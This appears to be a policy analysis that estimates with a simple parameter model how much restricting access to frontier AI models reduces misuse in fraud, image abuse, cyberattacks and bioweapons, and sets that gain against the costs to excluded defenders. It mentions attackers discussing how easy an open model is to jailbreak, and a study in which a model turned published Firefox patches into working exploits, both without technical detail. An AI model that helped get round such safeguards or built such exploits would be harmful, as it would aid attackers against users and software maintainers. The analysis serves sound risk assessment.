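Price also makes the substitutes more attractive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of long simulated attacks on a company network. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could make nearly two attempts with GLM-5.2 for the price of one with Opus. The comparison doesn't include Mythos, which costs far more to run than smaller models.

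### Three cases

The ranges in brackets are judgements. The last column shows the results if all the inputs are at their least favourable values or all are at their most favourable, both of which are unlikely.

| Case | *m* | *b* | *d* | *q* | Reduction | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fraud or image abuse | 0.3 (0.05–0.4) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.9 (0.4–0.95) | 0.95 (0.8–1) | 2% | Under 1% to 19% |
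| Advanced cyberattack, first weeks | 0.6 (0.3–0.8) | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | 0.8 (0.6–0.95) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 36% | 8% to 68% |
| Advanced cyberattack, once open models have nearly caught up | 0.6 (0.3–0.8) | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | 0.9 (0.8–0.95) | 0.9 (0.8–1) | 9% | 1% to 26% |

In the fraud case, *b* is only 0.5 because a request for an affectionate message looks innocent and a criminal business can pay people to lend it their identities. The low value makes little difference, since most of the people who are blocked find something nearly as good. Image abuse has more casual offenders but is spread over more products. With *m* at 0.15, *d* at 0.65 and *q* at 0.9, the reduction is 3%.

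For cyberattacks, *b* is higher because the published jailbreak tests went well for the developer, but it shouldn't be close to 1 because outsiders used Mythos Preview through a vendor. A *d* of 0.8 assumes that most capable attackers will try another model even if it is much worse. Some look for one quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by 25 June hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. These posts show interest but don't measure the share of attackers who switch, so they support a high *d* but not a specific value.

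The value of *m* depends heavily on the definition of harm. A value of 0.6 covers advanced attacks generally, many of which use stolen passwords or known flaws. If harm includes only attacks that need a newly discovered flaw, perhaps 90% would use the best model in its first weeks, and the reduction would be 55%.

These figures compare a gate with open access to the same hosted model without strong safeguards against hacking. Anthropic later added filters to such a model and released it to the public as Fable 5. If filters alone would stop 60% of the misuse and a gate would stop 80%, only the extra 20 percentage points are due to the gate. In the first weeks, the gate's added reduction would be 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.76, or about 9%.

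### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time across its range and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input varied | Fraud or image abuse | Cyberattack, first weeks | Cyberattack, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% | 9% |
| *m* | Under 1% to 3% | 18% to 49% | 5% to 12% |
| *b* | 1% to 3% | 27% to 41% | 7% to 10% |
| *d* | 1% to 9% | 34% to 39% | 7% to 13% |
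| *q* | 2% to 4% | 25% to 44% | 5% to 13% |

Uncertainty about *m* matters most in the first weeks of a cybersecurity release. For fraud and image abuse, *d* matters most, because misuse falls by more than a few per cent only if many offenders give up.

Over time, however, *q* has the largest effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the cyberattack estimate from 36% to 13%, and the accompanying rise in *d* cuts it further to 9%. Even 9% may be too high, because *m* should also fall once attackers have several equally good models to choose from. Stricter vetting can't make up for this, since even a perfect gate would raise the estimate only from 9% to 11%.

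A developer that always restricts its newest model can stay in the second row of the first table for longer, but it needs a real lead each time. Customers who missed the earlier version may also have to wait again.

### What a few months are worth

The length of the lead depends on the measurement. AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's separate estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months and uses GLM-5.3, a newer model. For general ability, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap widens until the next release, so the gap that Raschka puts at three months was only 64 days when the weights of the best open model came out on 4 November.

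These figures could understate the true lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

Suppose the reduction in advanced cyberattacks falls steadily from 36% to 9% while open models catch up, then stays at 9%. Over the gated model's first year, the reduction averages about 13% if open models take three months to catch up and 17% if they take seven. A longer lead therefore only modestly increases the reduction achieved by keeping attackers out.

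If defenders repair nothing in that time, part of even this gain may be temporary. If the number of exploitable flaws limits the damage, attackers will find the same flaws when the substitute arrives and do the same damage a few months later. The gain lasts if the limit is instead attackers' working time, because in October they will be busy with other targets and won't make up the attacks they couldn't carry out in May.

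Fixing security bugs can make the gain from gated access last. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months together. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better techniques for steering them, so not all of this was due to early access.

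Open-source projects without a large staff did much less. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average, but that figure was probably too low, because so early in the project it could include only flaws fixed quickly. Nearly five months in, the number of repairs was still only 26% of the number of flaws reported by May.

As a toy calculation, suppose that once open models have caught up, half the harm from advanced attacks would come through flaws that defenders could have found with the gated model. Repairing 26% of those flaws would prevent 13% of the later harm, and repairing 80% would prevent 40%. Both are more than the 9% that the gate still prevents by keeping people out. But not all of these repairs would be due to the gate, because defenders would also repair flaws after a public release. Attackers would then have the same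 tool, however, and could exploit some flaws before defenders repaired them.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already closed the gap. That may have been right for finding flaws, but open models didn't close the gap in writing attacks until about two months later. Defenders with access could use those two months, so Uren's conclusion is much stronger for organisations that couldn't or didn't use them.

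Repairs also take time to reach users, and publishing one before then can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 repairs to Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing.

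Firefox now ships updates every week, which is fast for software but slower than these attacks. The same approach failed against Google Chrome after similar spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Good defences can therefore stop an attacker who knows about one flaw. But a six-month lead may do little for a hospital that can't restart its systems to install updates, and a list of published repairs could leave it worse off.

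### What expert forecasts suggest

An estimate exists for biological weapons, but no comparable one appears to exist for fraud, image abuse or cyberattacks. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

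In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the experts' median estimate of the chance was 0.3% in the ordinary case and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The second estimate fell to 0.4% with two safeguards: developers would keep the weights of all frontier models closed and guard against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen customers and orders. That is a 68% reduction in the total risk, or an 89% reduction in the risk added by AI.

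Both percentages are far above the 36% for cyberattacks, mainly because they assume that every frontier model is closed and that DNA screening is in place. Blocked misusers then have no equally good open substitute, so *q* is low and stays low. DNA screening also works whichever model someone has used. The forecast therefore suggests how much coordinated controls might achieve, and a single developer's gate would achieve much less.

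These forecasts may be badly wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that tournament forecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did.

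In that study, forecasters expected the chance of an outbreak to only double if AI improved novices' laboratory performance fivefold. If harm generally rose with capability at this rate, a substitute with 30% of a gated model's capability would allow about 60% of the harm. Using 0.6 for *q* would lower the cyberattack estimate for the first weeks from 36% to 25%. Biology may be a poor guide to hacking, but the example shows how basing *q* on capability tests could make it too low.

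### Setting the costs beside the gains

The costs fall on different people and don't share a unit with the harm prevented, so the table puts them side by side.

| Case | Estimated reduction | Main costs | Does gating look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and image abuse | 2% | Identity checks and lost privacy for very large numbers of ordinary users | Rarely |
| Advanced cyberattack, first weeks | 36% | Excluded defenders, start-ups and researchers lose most of what the model offers | Yes, if the developer admits the people who can repair important software |
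| Advanced cyberattack, later | 9% | Continued paperwork, monitoring and mistaken refusals | Doubtful, unless attacks would be very damaging |

For fraud and image abuse, a developer can reduce misuse more, and with less burden, by filtering outputs and watching for accounts that run thousands of fake profiles than by gating access. A filter that blocks attempts to undress people in photographs barely affects honest users and needs no identity documents. Gating would make more sense for an unusually convenient product with a large share of the misuse and many casual users, such as Grok in January 2026. With *m* at 0.3, *b* at 0.7, *d* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.8, gating would reduce misuse by 14%, but xAI could probably have achieved most of that with a filter.

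An excluded company loses about 70% of the model's value (1 − *q*) early in a cybersecurity release, compared with 10% once *q* reaches 0.9. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objected to such exclusion when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams rather than to a limited number of companies. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but the slow repair of open-source software suggests that these groups need help, including people to make the repairs.

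The case for an early gate is therefore strong if the model has a real lead over other models, if access spreads quickly to those who maintain widely used software, and if the developer has a date or a test for ending the restriction. Without those conditions, the restriction delays attackers by only a few months, and much of the harm falls on the defenders it excludes.

Once open models have nearly caught up, excluded companies lose less because they too can use those models. The remaining costs are mostly administrative. Whether a 9% reduction justifies them depends on how much harm there would be without the gate, and so far there is little sign of a surge in harm. Blanco cites the AI writer Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weak evidence of safety,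 because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time for an attack to be prepared and discovered. But if serious attacks remain rare, even the early gate prevented less harm than its percentage suggests.

In biology, gated access could be worthwhile even if it reduced misuse by a much smaller percentage. The experts' forecasts imply that the full set of safeguards would lower the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 expected deaths a year. If access controls at one developer contributed only a tenth of that, they would prevent at least 85 expected deaths a year, which could justify refusing many honest applicants. This benefit depends on open models remaining less capable in biology. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation described in The Next Web's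 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so if a future open model can help a novice make a virus, refusals are unlikely to stop the novice from getting that help.
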